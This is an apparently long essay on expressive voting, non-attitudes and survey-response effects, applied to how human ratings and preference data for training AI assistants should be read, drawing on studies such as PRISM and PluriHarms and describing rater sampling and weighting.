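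People who think their vote won't matter may also vote carelessly, and a careless vote for the fair option looks the same as an expressive one. Shayo and Harel therefore added a third option. It paid the deciding voter the same as the unequal split but left the other voters with money at stake worse off. Hardly anyone would choose it on purpose, so votes for it measure error.

Other experiments found no effect. Kamenica and Egan Brad gave 459 participants $5, $10 or $15 each and asked groups of nine whether to equalise the money. Participants favoured equalising in 49% of all choices, but their chance of deciding the outcome made no difference. Tyran's 220 participants tended to support a donation to charity when they expected others to support it. They may have wanted to be on the winning side. That motive is also unrelated to the outcome, but it differs from the one in the formula.

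Tyran and Wagner reviewed nine experiments, of which two clearly supported the theory, three supported it weakly and four did not support it. When Wiese and Jong-A-Pin varied the size of the electorate, left-wing participants behaved as the theory predicts, but right-wing participants did not.

Tyran and Wagner attribute part of this to the methods. Enlarging an electorate lowers each person's chance of deciding the result, but it also changes how many people the result affects. Drawing one voter at random to decide the result gives the experimenter exact control over that chance, but makes the chosen voter fully responsible for the result, unlike voters in an election. It also draws unusual attention to the odds, which most people don't think about when they vote. Low stakes can probably increase expressive voting, but the experiments give no reliable estimate of how much.

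### Expressive answers in surveys

A survey answer usually decides nothing, so the theory suggests that many answers will express attitudes. In the United States, Democrats and Republicans often answer factual questions in ways that favour their own party. Researchers have tested whether they believe these answers by paying for correct ones, so that anyone who knowingly gives a wrong answer to support their party gives up money.

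In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues offered some respondents an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate for each correct answer. The average gap between the parties' answers fell from 11.8% of the scale to 5.3%. In a second experiment, it fell from 14.5% to 5.8% when the researchers paid for correct answers, and to 2.8% when they also paid for answers of "don't know". Nearly half of the answers in that last group were "don't know", which the researchers placed at the middle of the scale, so part of the final drop comes from the scoring.

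Robbett and Matthews (2018), in *Partisan bias and expressive voting*, come closer to varying p itself. They asked some people to vote on the answers to factual questions and others to answer as individuals whose own choice was decisive. Voters gave more partisan answers. In a 2020 article for Nieman Lab, the two researchers argue that people use votes to affirm their party even when voting anonymously, though they suggest that Covid-19 may be an exception.

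In *Expressive Survey Responding*, Malka and Adelman dispute the common conclusion that many partisans don't believe what they tell surveys. Researchers usually count an answer as expressive only if it supports the respondent's side and misstates what the respondent privately thinks. But a person can want to support their party and also believe what they say. Studies show that answers change when respondents are offered money, but the money may have led them to think harder rather than to stop lying.

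Malka and Adelman also point out that most of the questions in the two best-known payment studies were about matters on which the parties differed only mildly. In one of those studies, by Prior, Sood and Khanna, payment cut partisan bias from 9.9% to 3.8%, and asking people to be accurate cut it to 3.4%. Neither method reduced the bias when the questions mentioned that the economic figures came from George W. Bush's presidency, although people should be most tempted to cheer for their party when a question brings party to mind.

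More recent evidence is also mixed. *Less Partisan but No More Competent* reports four experiments, in the United States and Israel, on whether people can tell factual statements from opinions. People were less partisan at this than they had seemed, but no more accurate, and the researchers concluded that some survey answers are insincere. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* describes an experiment that points the other way, which Graham ran with more than 2,800 American adults in April and May 2025. Graham accepts that payment reduces partisan bias, but says researchers don't yet know whether the bias comes from lying or from biased reasoning that distorts how people turn their impressions into an answer.

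Researchers cannot directly copy any of these payment studies for value judgements about AI. They can pay people for giving the correct unemployment rate, but there is no answer key for whether an assistant should report tax fraud. Bullock and colleagues suggested that people might misreport their attitudes on prominent political issues, but tested only factual beliefs. Malka and Adelman say there is no convincing evidence that people do this.

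### What an AI rating decides

Someone who presses thumbs-down under a reply rarely knows how the developer will use the rating. The developer may discard it, use it to train a reward model, or give it a small weight beside other signals. A single rating usually doesn't decide an outcome. If 100 people rate a reply, changing one rating from *bad* to *good* raises the share of *good* ratings by one percentage point, and the effect on the finished model may be too small to notice.

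The low-cost theory still applies if p stands for the rater's share of influence. A user might enjoy an assistant that flatters them, but mark a flattering reply *bad* because they disapprove of flattery. They give up almost nothing by doing this, since their rating is very unlikely to make their own assistant less flattering. If they could set the assistant's behaviour themselves, they might keep the flattery.

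A rater with little influence can still have a large stake. A rater who cares about all users might value a better reply at 0.1 units for each of 100 million people, which makes B 10 million. Even if their influence, p, were one in a million, p × B would be 10, well above an E of 1. Such a rater would have a reason to judge carefully, though few raters are likely to do this calculation.

A rating with few consequences for the rater may also be what the developer needs. Shayo and Harel's observers, who had nothing to gain, overwhelmingly chose the equal split, while people with money at stake chose it much less often. A developer who wants to know which behaviour people consider right might prefer answers from people with nothing at stake, but one who wants to know what customers will choose needs to give raters a stake.

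No published experiment appears to have varied the consequences of rating an AI reply and measured whether the rating changed. The closest work uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) ran five experiments in which players responded to offers from people or from an AI, and told some players that their choices would train an AI.

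WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* describes experiments with about 200 to 300 participants each and payouts of $1 to $6. Participants who thought they were training an AI insisted on a fair share more often, even when this cost them a few dollars. They kept doing so after learning that their choices no longer trained anything.

The first result suggests that people respond to what their behaviour will teach a machine, as they would if they wanted a fair AI. Being asked to set an example may also have made expressing fairness more satisfying. The second result fits a habit or an expressive motive better than an attempt to influence the AI, because by then there was nothing to influence. But unlike people who press a button under a reply, these players gave up real money to act on their view.

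A direct test could use the random draw from the voting experiments. Participants would submit their own questions and rate two styles of reply, such as a flattering one and a frank one. Each participant's rating would have a set chance of deciding which style their own assistant used for the next month. That chance would be 100%, 10%, 0.1% or zero, depending on the group, and the researchers would tell participants truthfully which it was. All groups would see the same replies and receive the same payment. Participants would also rate a third, plainly useless reply, so that the researchers could see how many were answering carelessly.

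If raters were expressing disapproval that they wouldn't act on, *bad* ratings for flattery would become more common as the chance of a rating counting fell. Detecting a change from 29% to 40%, as in Shayo and Harel's experiment, would take about 290 people per group at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. A flat result would be harder to interpret, because raters might mean what they say or might be ignoring the odds. The researchers would also have to watch for people who exaggerate when they think their rating will count.

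### Stated priorities and the replies people reward

Researchers can compare what people say they value with what they rate highly. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) makes this comparison using 29,347 replies from the PRISM dataset, each scored from 1 to 100.

Seven sliders in the PRISM survey recorded people's stated priorities: factuality, helpfulness, fluency, safety, creativity, covering several viewpoints, and reflecting the participant's values. Many people placed almost every slider near the top, so the researchers measured each answer against that person's own average to show what the person cares about more than other things. Thirty-three people rated all seven identically and so had no relative priorities to study.

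The researchers then used software to measure twelve features of each reply. Seven were meant to stand in for the qualities in the survey. For example, the software counted numbers and capitalised words for factuality, and cautionary phrases for safety. The other five, which the survey had not asked about, were length, lists and headings, positive tone, praise for the user, and refusals or disclaimers. The researchers compared only replies to the same message, which held the rater and the question constant.

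Length had the strongest association with scores. A reply one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, after allowing for the other features, the model that wrote it and its position on the screen. The figure was 3.69 for relevance to the message, 1.93 for lists and headings, and −2.14 for refusals and disclaimers. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference, at 0.05.

Chen and colleagues next asked whether people who gave a quality higher priority also rewarded its text measure more. On average they did not. A one-standard-deviation increase in a stated priority raised the reward for the matching feature by 0.09 points (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25). Helpfulness was a partial exception. People who rated it as more important in absolute terms gave more weight to relevance, but the result for relative priorities was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

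Participants' ratings matched the priorities they stated in the survey when the researchers measured the models' qualities by people's perceptions. With measures based on the text, participants had seemed to reward long replies with bullet points instead of the qualities they said they valued. For the perception measures, the researchers split the participants in half and used one half's ratings to estimate how factual, creative or safe each of the 21 models seemed. People in the other half who prioritised a quality gave higher scores to models that seemed strong on it, by 0.93 points on average, or 0.85 with the other measures included in the same analysis.

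General quality doesn't fully explain the link between people's stated priorities and the models they favoured. A model that people find helpful also tends to seem factual and fluent, and the seven perceived qualities had an average correlation of 0.92 across models. But when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality, the average link fell to −0.06. People who said they cared about creativity favoured models that others found creative, not just models that were generally liked.

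The text measures were poor proxies for what participants noticed. Once the other features were taken into account, counts of cautionary phrases barely predicted whether participants thought a reply was safe, and counts of numbers and names barely predicted whether they thought it was factual. Longer replies did seem more factual and informative to participants, so a person could reward length while sincerely believing that they were rewarding information. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the longer replies were in fact more accurate.

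Participants' specific requests matched their behaviour better than their general priorities did. The software found written requests for shorter replies from 7% of participants and for longer ones from 24%, although it missed many indirect requests. People who asked for shorter replies gave length less weight in their scores, even when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities on the seven sliders added no detectable information about how much they rewarded length.

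Participants also rated how much each quality mattered in choosing their favourite reply. These importance ratings closely followed their ratings of how well the reply did on the same quality (standardised association 0.55), but were only weakly related to the measured features (about 0.03 for the matching feature and 0.05 for length). Participants gave both sets of ratings together after the conversation, so some may have worked out afterwards why they must have liked the reply.

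Raters' stated priorities and written feedback did little to help predict their individual choices. A model that used the same weights for everyone ranked 65.8% of reply pairs correctly. Adding stated priorities produced no detectable improvement, and adding written feedback improved accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. A better model of raters in general, with no personal information, improved it by 1.11 points. Raters differed in how much they rewarded length, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to measure this reliably for any one of them.

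Chen and colleagues added the comparison of text measures and perceptions after writing their plan, so it is exploratory. The study covers only short replies from models available in late 2023. The link with perceptions is based on averages over many raters and models, which may make it look steadier than a measure based on single replies.

The near-zero link doesn't show that participants were expressing attitudes in the survey. For example, participants rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100 on average, but cautionary phrases barely affected their scores. They may have called safety important because they wanted to be seen to approve of it. But cautionary phrases also had almost no relation to perceived safety, so participants may have rewarded safety as they understood it and the software may have failed to detect it.

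People may also not know what drives their own scores, or their judgements may depend on the request. In PRISM, length affected scores more in conversations about controversial topics, and refusals lowered them less. A single ranking of priorities can't capture these differences. Some participants may have worked out their priorities only when answering the survey.

Even if the survey answers and the scores agreed, raters might still have been expressing attitudes rather than reporting preferences. A person who says that honesty matters and then marks down a dishonest reply is consistent, but may have been expressing approval of honesty both times. Neither answer committed them to using an honest assistant. In PRISM, the scores did have one immediate effect, because each conversation continued with the highest-scoring model. But every participant scored under that rule, so the data can't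 show how the scores would have changed if more or less had depended on them.

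## Ratings from people who hold no settled opinion

Raters can report a preference or express an attitude only if they have one. Someone who reads about an assistant that reported its user's tax fraud may never have considered whether an assistant should do that, but still has to press a button. Survey researchers call an answer a *non-attitude* when the person has no opinion on the question and answers because somebody asked. A *constructed preference* is a judgement that a person forms while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. Both are recorded as a one or a zero, so the data can't distinguish them from firm opinions.

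### People who answer at random

In the late 1950s, researchers asked the same American voters the same policy questions in three interviews, each about two years apart. Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), found that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

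Converse found that people's first and second answers to a question predicted their third equally well. If they had been changing their views gradually, the second answer should have predicted the third better. He proposed that some people held a fixed view and everyone else picked a side at random each time. This "black and white" model fitted almost perfectly for the question of whether government or private business should handle housing and electric power. It fitted other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small group who really had changed their minds.

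If a share *s* of people hold fixed views and the rest guess, the share who take the same side twice is

s + (1 − s)/2

Setting this to 13/20 gives s = 0.3, so roughly 30% of people would have had a settled opinion on a typical question. Converse put the figure below 20% for the question on housing and power.

The model also shows that a steady answer doesn't prove someone has an opinion. A person who guesses will give the same answer in all three interviews one time in four. Out of 100 people, 30 would give steady answers because they hold a view and 17 or 18 would do so by luck, so more than a third of the steady group would have no opinion.

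Converse found that people who had raised a subject themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to the same questions, which is evidence against blaming the instability on badly written questions. He concluded that each issue has its own small public that cares about it. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions did cause most of the instability, and that people's views looked fairly stable once he corrected for measurement error. Under either explanation, a developer can't reliably predict a person's next answer from a single earlier one.

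How steady people's views were depended heavily on the subject. Views on jobs and racial policy were steadier than views on foreign aid, and party loyalty was far steadier than any view on policy. Views on many questions about AI behaviour are probably more like those on foreign aid, because most people have never had to decide, for example, when an AI assistant should break a confidence.

### Answers that are good enough

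People who could work out an opinion don't always make the effort. In 1991 the survey researcher Jon Krosnick used the term *satisficing* for giving an answer that is merely acceptable. To answer carefully, respondents must understand the question, search their memory, weigh what they recall and choose an option. Someone who is tired, bored or struggling may skip some of this and pick the first reasonable option, give every item the same rating, or agree with whatever the question asserts.

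Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional Manipulation Checks*, tested how often people answer questions without reading the instructions. They hid an instruction in a block of text telling participants to ignore the question underneath and click on the page's title instead. Nearly half of the students in the first experiment answered the question anyway.

The habit of agreeing with a statement whatever it says is called acquiescence, or agreement bias. Agreeing is polite, and it takes less thought than finding a reason to object. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser measured the habit in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). About 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. In a second, randomly chosen group, 57% agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. If the groups were alike, at least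 17% of people would have agreed with both contradictory statements. A developer who asks people to rate only "An AI assistant should report serious crimes" would count people as supporters even if they would also have agreed with the opposite statement.

Offering *don't know* as an answer reduces the number of people who report opinions they don't hold. In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which didn't exist. About a third gave an opinion. Far fewer gave one when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion.

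A *don't know* option makes it easy for people who have an opinion to avoid giving it. In 2002, Krosnick and colleagues compared survey questions with and without the option and found that leaving it out did not make answers less consistent over time. People chose it more often late in a survey and when they were putting in little effort. A *pass* button therefore removes some real opinions along with some guesses. Developers can record the passes to find items that many people skip, which are probably unclear or unfamiliar.

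### Judgements formed while answering

In "The Construction of Preference" (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often have no existing ranking to report. They form one when asked, and the way a researcher asks affects which considerations they use. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had shown this in 1971 with pairs of bets. One bet in each pair offered a good chance of a small win and the other a small chance of a large win. Students chose between them, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of 173 students, 73% put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. The students paid more attention to the odds when choosing and to the size of the prize when setting a price.

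In *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) divide answering an attitude question into four steps. People interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, use them to form a judgement, and choose a response. An earlier question can interfere at any step, most simply by bringing some beliefs to mind before others.

A 1948 survey shows how much question order can affect answers. When interviewers began by asking whether the United States should let communist reporters in to send back news as they saw it, 36% of Americans said yes. When they first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, 73% said the United States should admit communist ones. The earlier question had made people think about fairness between the two countries.

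Rewording a question can change people's answers even when the meaning stays the same. In 1941, Donald Rugg reported that 62% of Americans would not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% would forbid them. *Forbid* sounds harsher than *not allow*. Survey items about AI often use words like these, for instance when they ask whether developers should *allow* an assistant to discuss suicide methods or *forbid* it to.

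A constructed preference still has some value. A person who says yes because of fairness does care about fairness. But the answer depends on a cue, and the developer may later use the answer in situations where that cue is missing.

### Looking for non-attitudes in AI ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two collections of ratings. They sort answers into four kinds.

| Kind of answer | Where it comes from | Typical sign | Suggested handling |
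|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference and answers to finish the task | Wild swings on content that offers little to prefer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgement from whatever stands out | Scores change with wording or context | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the task, the scale or the reply | High scores for obvious failures | Fix the task or screen raters |
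| Genuine preference | The rater holds a view, though perhaps not a fully formed one | Scores hold steady and predict choices | Train on it, and represent disagreement |

To help identify raters who hold no settled opinion, a developer can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order in which two replies appear, or ask several questions about the same value. Converse used a version of the last check and found that the average association between views on different domestic issues was 0.53 among candidates for Congress but 0.23 among the public. This check can mislead, because a person may hold firm views that don't line up in the usual way.

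One of the collections was PRISM, which used scores from 1 to 100. The other was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 Americans to rate the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100 for how much harm a helpful and accurate answer would do. A language model had rewritten each of several thousand starting requests at eleven levels of harm, from innocent to plainly dangerous. The researchers then selected mostly borderline cases, aiming to take 64% from the middle three levels.

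Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem. It comes from only seven pairs of requests, each rated by up to 100 people, and in four of those pairs the requests differed in a way that should affect the score. For instance, one request was about how a school records grades, and its partner was about what personal details the school keeps. When the researchers examined the pairs more closely, they counted an answer as consistent if the person rated the more harmful request more than 15 points higher. The headline figure includes all 106 such answers among its 240 inconsistent ones.

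In the closer examination, which gives a better estimate, 11.6% of answers were inconsistent. On the three pairs that made the same request in different words, 47 of 281 answers (16.7%) scored the two versions more than 30 points apart. On the other four pairs, 31 of 392 (7.9%) scored the less harmful request more than 15 points higher. One person gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and ignore its alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels and suppress automatic shutdown. In a small follow-up survey, about 13% of the 15 participants scored reworded versions of the same item at least 15 points apart.

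The PRISM figure has a different problem. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues report that 24,138 of 43,933 pairs, or 55%, were inconsistent at the same level of similarity. PRISM has 8,011 conversations with up to four replies to each opening message, which gives up to six pairs per conversation, or about 48,000 in all. If these make up most of the 43,933, the figure mainly compares different replies to the same message, which participants were supposed to score differently. The researchers also report that the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, which is close to the 55% rate, so the same doubt applies. The 20% figure is safer, though still only a rough guide.

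### The 44 repeated cases

To find clearer failures, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to 44 in which one person had scored an identical reply to the same message from the same model. The two scores in each pair differed by 35 points on average. One participant said "Hello" on three occasions, got "Hi there! How can I help you today?" each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, 4 (9%) as measurement artifacts and 1 (2%) as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. In one of the constructed preferences, the same person scored a neutral answer to whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on which thought came first. In the artifacts, the model only repeated the user's message, and one participant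 gave this a 91.

The 57% is a share of only those cases that Ghafouri and colleagues selected because the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They say the data cannot show how common non-attitudes are among repeats that received similar scores. They also classified cases partly by content, calling a case a non-attitude when they could think of no preference that would explain the scores. This definition largely explains why all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes.

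Only 4 of the 44 cases concerned values. The researchers classified three as constructed preferences, one as a genuine but unsettled view, and none as non-attitudes. A greeting rated 10 and then 100 shows that some people fill in rating scales carelessly or without a view, but it is little evidence of how they judge abortion or political neutrality, the judgements that most worry Ghafouri and colleagues.

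Some of the repeated ratings may have been given on the same screen. After the opening message in Kirk and colleagues' task, participants rated two replies from the same model side by side (*PRISM-X*, 2026). The software sampled these replies with some randomness, but a model can easily produce the same words twice in answer to "Hello". Different scores for identical texts on one screen are still odd, but they don't show an opinion changing over time. The participant who gave three scores must have done so over at least two turns.

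### Consistent raters and strict raters

Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters gave lower harm ratings than other raters. A large sample would average out their errors only if their ratings scattered around the same average as everyone else's, so collecting more ratings would not remove this bias.

To measure this, they grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

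inconsistency = variance of the person's scores within the theme ÷ variance expected from a random set of that person's scores

A ratio near 1 means the person's scores vary as much within a theme as across the whole collection, while a low ratio means the person rates the theme uniformly. When the researchers split raters at the median, the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. The correlation between a person's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

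The upper limit of the scale could produce part of this gap. A person who scores everything between 95 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Dividing the variance within a theme by the person's overall variance corrects for that simple case, but not for all cases. Suppose a lenient rater gives five requests on a severe theme 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five on a mild theme 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A strict rater scores each request 30 points higher, up to the maximum of 100. The lenient rater's ratio is 0.27 on both themes. The strict rater's is 0.12 on the severe theme, which looks much more consistent, and 0.37 on the mild one. How much of the 13 points comes from the upper limit therefore depends on the mix of themes.

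A more serious problem is that requests on the same theme were meant to differ. The example Li and colleagues gave their language model ranged from asking how a lock works inside to asking how to pick one quickly without leaving a trace. A rater who scores the first request 5 and the second 90 has noticed the difference and gets a high ratio as a result, while a rater who gives 90 to anything about lock-picking gets a low one. The ratio may partly measure how finely people distinguish between requests. If so, removing raters with high ratios would remove some of the more careful ones.

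Filtering out inconsistent raters seems to change the majority verdict on harm for about 11% of requests, rather than the 18.6% that Ghafouri and colleagues report. Their simulation repeatedly drew five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The published figure seems to combine both comparisons, which together make 28 out of 150, or 18.7%.

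Even that rate is probably too high for ordinary requests, because the researchers chose many borderline ones, whose majority ratings flip easily. If 45% of people consider a request harmful, a panel of five will return a harmful majority 41% of the time, and two such panels will disagree nearly half the time. Repeating the draws, as the researchers did, makes flips less likely, but they remain more likely than they would be in everyday use.

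Nobody knows whether the flipped verdicts were better, because raters can be consistent and still be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters improves a reward model. They found that age, education, politics and other personal traits hardly predict who will be inconsistent, so developers can't screen people in advance.

### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different failures need different remedies. This answers engineers who might object that existing statistical models can already estimate how error-prone each rater and each item is. A non-attitude contains no information about values and should be discarded, whereas a constructed preference contains some, as long as the developer knows what prompted it. If someone picks the same reply in 75% of contexts, they say, it is reasonable to treat this as a weak preference and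 train on it. This argument is convincing. They also argue that ordinary error models can't handle errors that all lean towards leniency, but this claim depends on the 13-point gap and shares its weaknesses.

Inattention seems likely to explain some inconsistent ratings, since rating tasks can be long. PluriHarms raters answered 60 survey questions, took a two-minute break and then judged 150 requests, with a median time of 65 minutes for the task. But Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistent ratings persist among people who pass attention checks and perform well on clear cases, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and subject. The cause matters because tired raters need a shorter task, while people with no view need a different question or permission to pass.

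Repeating items to check whether people answer consistently adds little to the cost. In the researchers' example, five people each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents a rating, which costs $5,000, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250. The researchers recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, with at least 20 other items before each repeat so that people don't simply remember their first answer. At their suggested repeat rate of 5% to 8%, each person would have to rate roughly 200 to 400 items. This is feasible for paid workers but not for most users of a chat product, who only occasionally give a thumbs up or down and never see the same reply twice.

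Ghafouri and colleagues concede that training may come to rely less on human ratings as developers use tasks with checkable answers, although they expect people to keep judging what is safe or acceptable. They also agree that large studies still have to establish how common these failures are and how much they affect finished models.

### Asking moral questions again

Repeated questions give clearer evidence when researchers plan the repeats. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants faced the same choices in ten sessions over two weeks, and only the order varied. On controversial cases they changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found a decision difficult or took longer over it.

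Those answers are much steadier than the ones Converse studied. People were asked again after days rather than years, which makes it easier to remember an earlier choice, but the questions were also more concrete. People can reason about two patients with stated ages and medical histories even if they have never considered kidney allocation before. An AI reply is also concrete, so people may judge it more consistently than a general statement about how AI should behave.

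A rater who changes an answer may have reconsidered and improved their view rather than made an error. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani and colleagues, 2026), more than 400 participants made kidney allocation decisions over three to five sessions. They changed their answers to repeated cases about 6% to 20% of the time. Some also seemed to change how much weight they gave to different features of the patients, which looks more like a change of mind than a slip. Simple models trained to predict people's choices did worse on those who changed more. Repeating a question can show a developer that an answer has changed, but the developer has to ask the rater whether there was a reason.

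Even consistent raters can answer differently when the form changes. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned paid workers to five versions of a task labelling tweets as hateful or offensive. The definitions and tweets stayed the same, but the versions differed in details such as whether both questions appeared on one screen and which came first. The share of tweets labelled hateful or offensive varied between versions, as did the predictions of models trained on the labels. Researchers who used only one version would not have seen these differences.

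### Errors that averaging removes

Averaging works well against errors that point in different directions. If individual scores scatter around the true average with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the mean is

25 / √n

where *n* is the number of independent raters. It is 2.5 points for 100 raters and 0.25 for 10,000. A bias that all raters share doesn't shrink. If a question's wording raises everyone's score by 13 points, the average will be about 13 points too high with 100 raters and with 10,000. The typical total error, combining both sources, falls only from 13.2 to 13.0, while the larger sample makes the wrong answer look far more precise.

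PluriHarms contains one pair of similar requests for which differences between individual ratings cancelled out, and another for which they did not. In the first pair, both requests asked how to find weaknesses in software by taking it apart, and 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. In the second pair, both requests concerned a reactor. A similar share of raters, 24%, scored them that far apart, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, and more raters would not have closed that gap. The wording may have misled people, or they may have seen a real difference between ignoring alarms to raise reactivity quickly and suppressing a shutdown to get more power. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the requests as equivalent, based on one researcher's judgement, and acknowledge that others might disagree.

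When raters with no settled opinion answer at random, they pull the result of one-word ratings towards 50%. Suppose 30% of raters have a view about a statement, 80% of those agree with it, and the remaining 70% of raters guess. The share of *agree* answers will be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 59%, however many people take part. A developer who only wants to know which side is ahead can still find out, with enough raters to tell 59% from 50%. But a developer who reads 59% as the strength of public support will think the public is divided, when 80% of those with a view agree.

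Agreement bias can reverse the result. Suppose 30% of raters have a view and only 40% of them agree with the statement, while those without a view say *agree* 60% of the time because it is easier. The total is then 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 54%, a majority for a statement that most people with a view reject. If the developer gives half the raters the opposite statement, 60% of that half will agree with it, which counts as 40% support for the original. The two halves average 47%, which correctly shows a majority against the statement, but the guesses still make that majority look smaller than it is among people with a view.

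## Asking a public: who is asked and what they rate

Before collecting ratings, a developer has to decide whom to ask and who will write the items. A badly chosen group of raters, like a loaded question, causes an error that doesn't shrink as the group grows.

### Ways of finding raters

The cheapest raters are users who volunteer. The standard warning about them is a 1936 election poll by the American magazine *Literary Digest*, which posted about ten million mock ballots and got more than two million back. The returned ballots pointed to a clear win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won with 61% of the vote. The mailing lists contained too many well-off people, and Roosevelt's opponents were more likely to reply. George Gallup predicted the winner from a far smaller sample.

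Ratings in chat products also come from volunteers. They leave out most users, who never press a rating button, and everyone who is affected by the product without using it, such as a job applicant whose letter is sorted by an employer's AI assistant.

Paid raters will read long instructions and judge hundreds of items, but their number is often small. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors. Paid raters also follow the developer's guidelines, so their ratings partly reflect what the developer told them to value.

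Survey companies keep online panels of people who answer questions for money. A researcher sets quotas, such as equal numbers of men and women, and the company invites panel members until it meets them. This method is quick and fairly cheap, and PRISM used it to recruit its census-matched British and American groups. The quotas control the mix of ages and genders, but all the participants are people who chose to join a panel.

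In a random sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, for instance when the researcher draws postal addresses by lot. The usual margin of error assumes this. For 1,000 people split evenly between two answers, it is 1.96 × √(0.25/1000), or about 3 percentage points. Researchers also know whom they invited, which helps them study who didn't reply. But most people who are invited don't reply. Pew Research Center reported that only 6% of the people it tried to reach in its American telephone polls took part in 2018, so even a random sample contains a good deal of self-selection.

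### What weighting can repair

Weighting corrects a sample by counting some people's answers more than others'. Suppose a developer asks 100 people whether an assistant should refuse to joke about religion. Half of the population is under 50, but 80 of the 100 raters are. If 30% of the younger raters and 70% of the older ones agree, the unweighted result is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%.

Each rater's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Younger raters get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and older ones get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted result is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 70 = 50%, which is correct if the raters in each age group resemble other people of that age.

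The correction costs precision, because 20 people now supply half of the answer. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw²

where w is each person's weight. Here it gives 100²/156.25 = 64, so the weighted sample is about as precise as an unweighted one of 64 people.

Weighting fails when the developer hasn't measured the relevant difference. Suppose that age makes no difference to people's answers, but heavy chatbot users make up 20% of the population and 60% of the panel, in both age groups. Only 20% of heavy users agree with a proposed rule, compared with 60% of everyone else. In each age group of the panel, 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 36% agree, so any weighting by age also gives 36%. The true figure is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 60 = 52%, so the developer wrongly reports that a clear majority opposes the rule.

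To correct for having too few light chatbot users on the panel, the developer would have to ask raters how often they use chatbots, find a reliable figure for the whole population, and give light users' answers extra weight. This would not work if the panel contained no light users at all.

### Who writes the items

Even a perfectly representative group of people can rate only the items they are shown. A developer who writes every item therefore decides which subjects and compromises they can consider. PRISM partly limited this control by letting participants start their own conversations, although the models still supplied the replies.

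Ratings also depend on how general an item is. In *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), John Nelson writes that everyone supports fairness in the abstract, while people argue fiercely about affirmative action. He also thinks asking people to rate policy proposals has limited value for a new technology, because opinions about it can change quickly as people learn more, while the values behind those opinions change more slowly. He cites a survey of more than 2,000 Americans in which over 90% supported freedom of speech and over 80% supported privacy.

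A developer can therefore get stable agreement by asking about broad values, but then has to decide what those values require in a particular case. Asking about the case itself removes that step, but the answer may be a constructed preference, meaning one that people form in response to the question.

### How Polis works

Polis is an online tool that lets participants write statements for each other to vote on. Taiwan's government used it in 2015 to consult people about regulating Uber. An organiser sets a topic and adds a few *seed statements* as examples. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose *agree*, *disagree* or *pass*. They can also submit their own statements, but they can't reply to each other.

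With hundreds of statements, nobody votes on all of them. The result is a table that is mostly blank, like this invented one:

| | Be honest | Protect free speech, even if offensive | Put the common good before individual rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | agree | disagree | agree |
| Ben | agree | disagree | |
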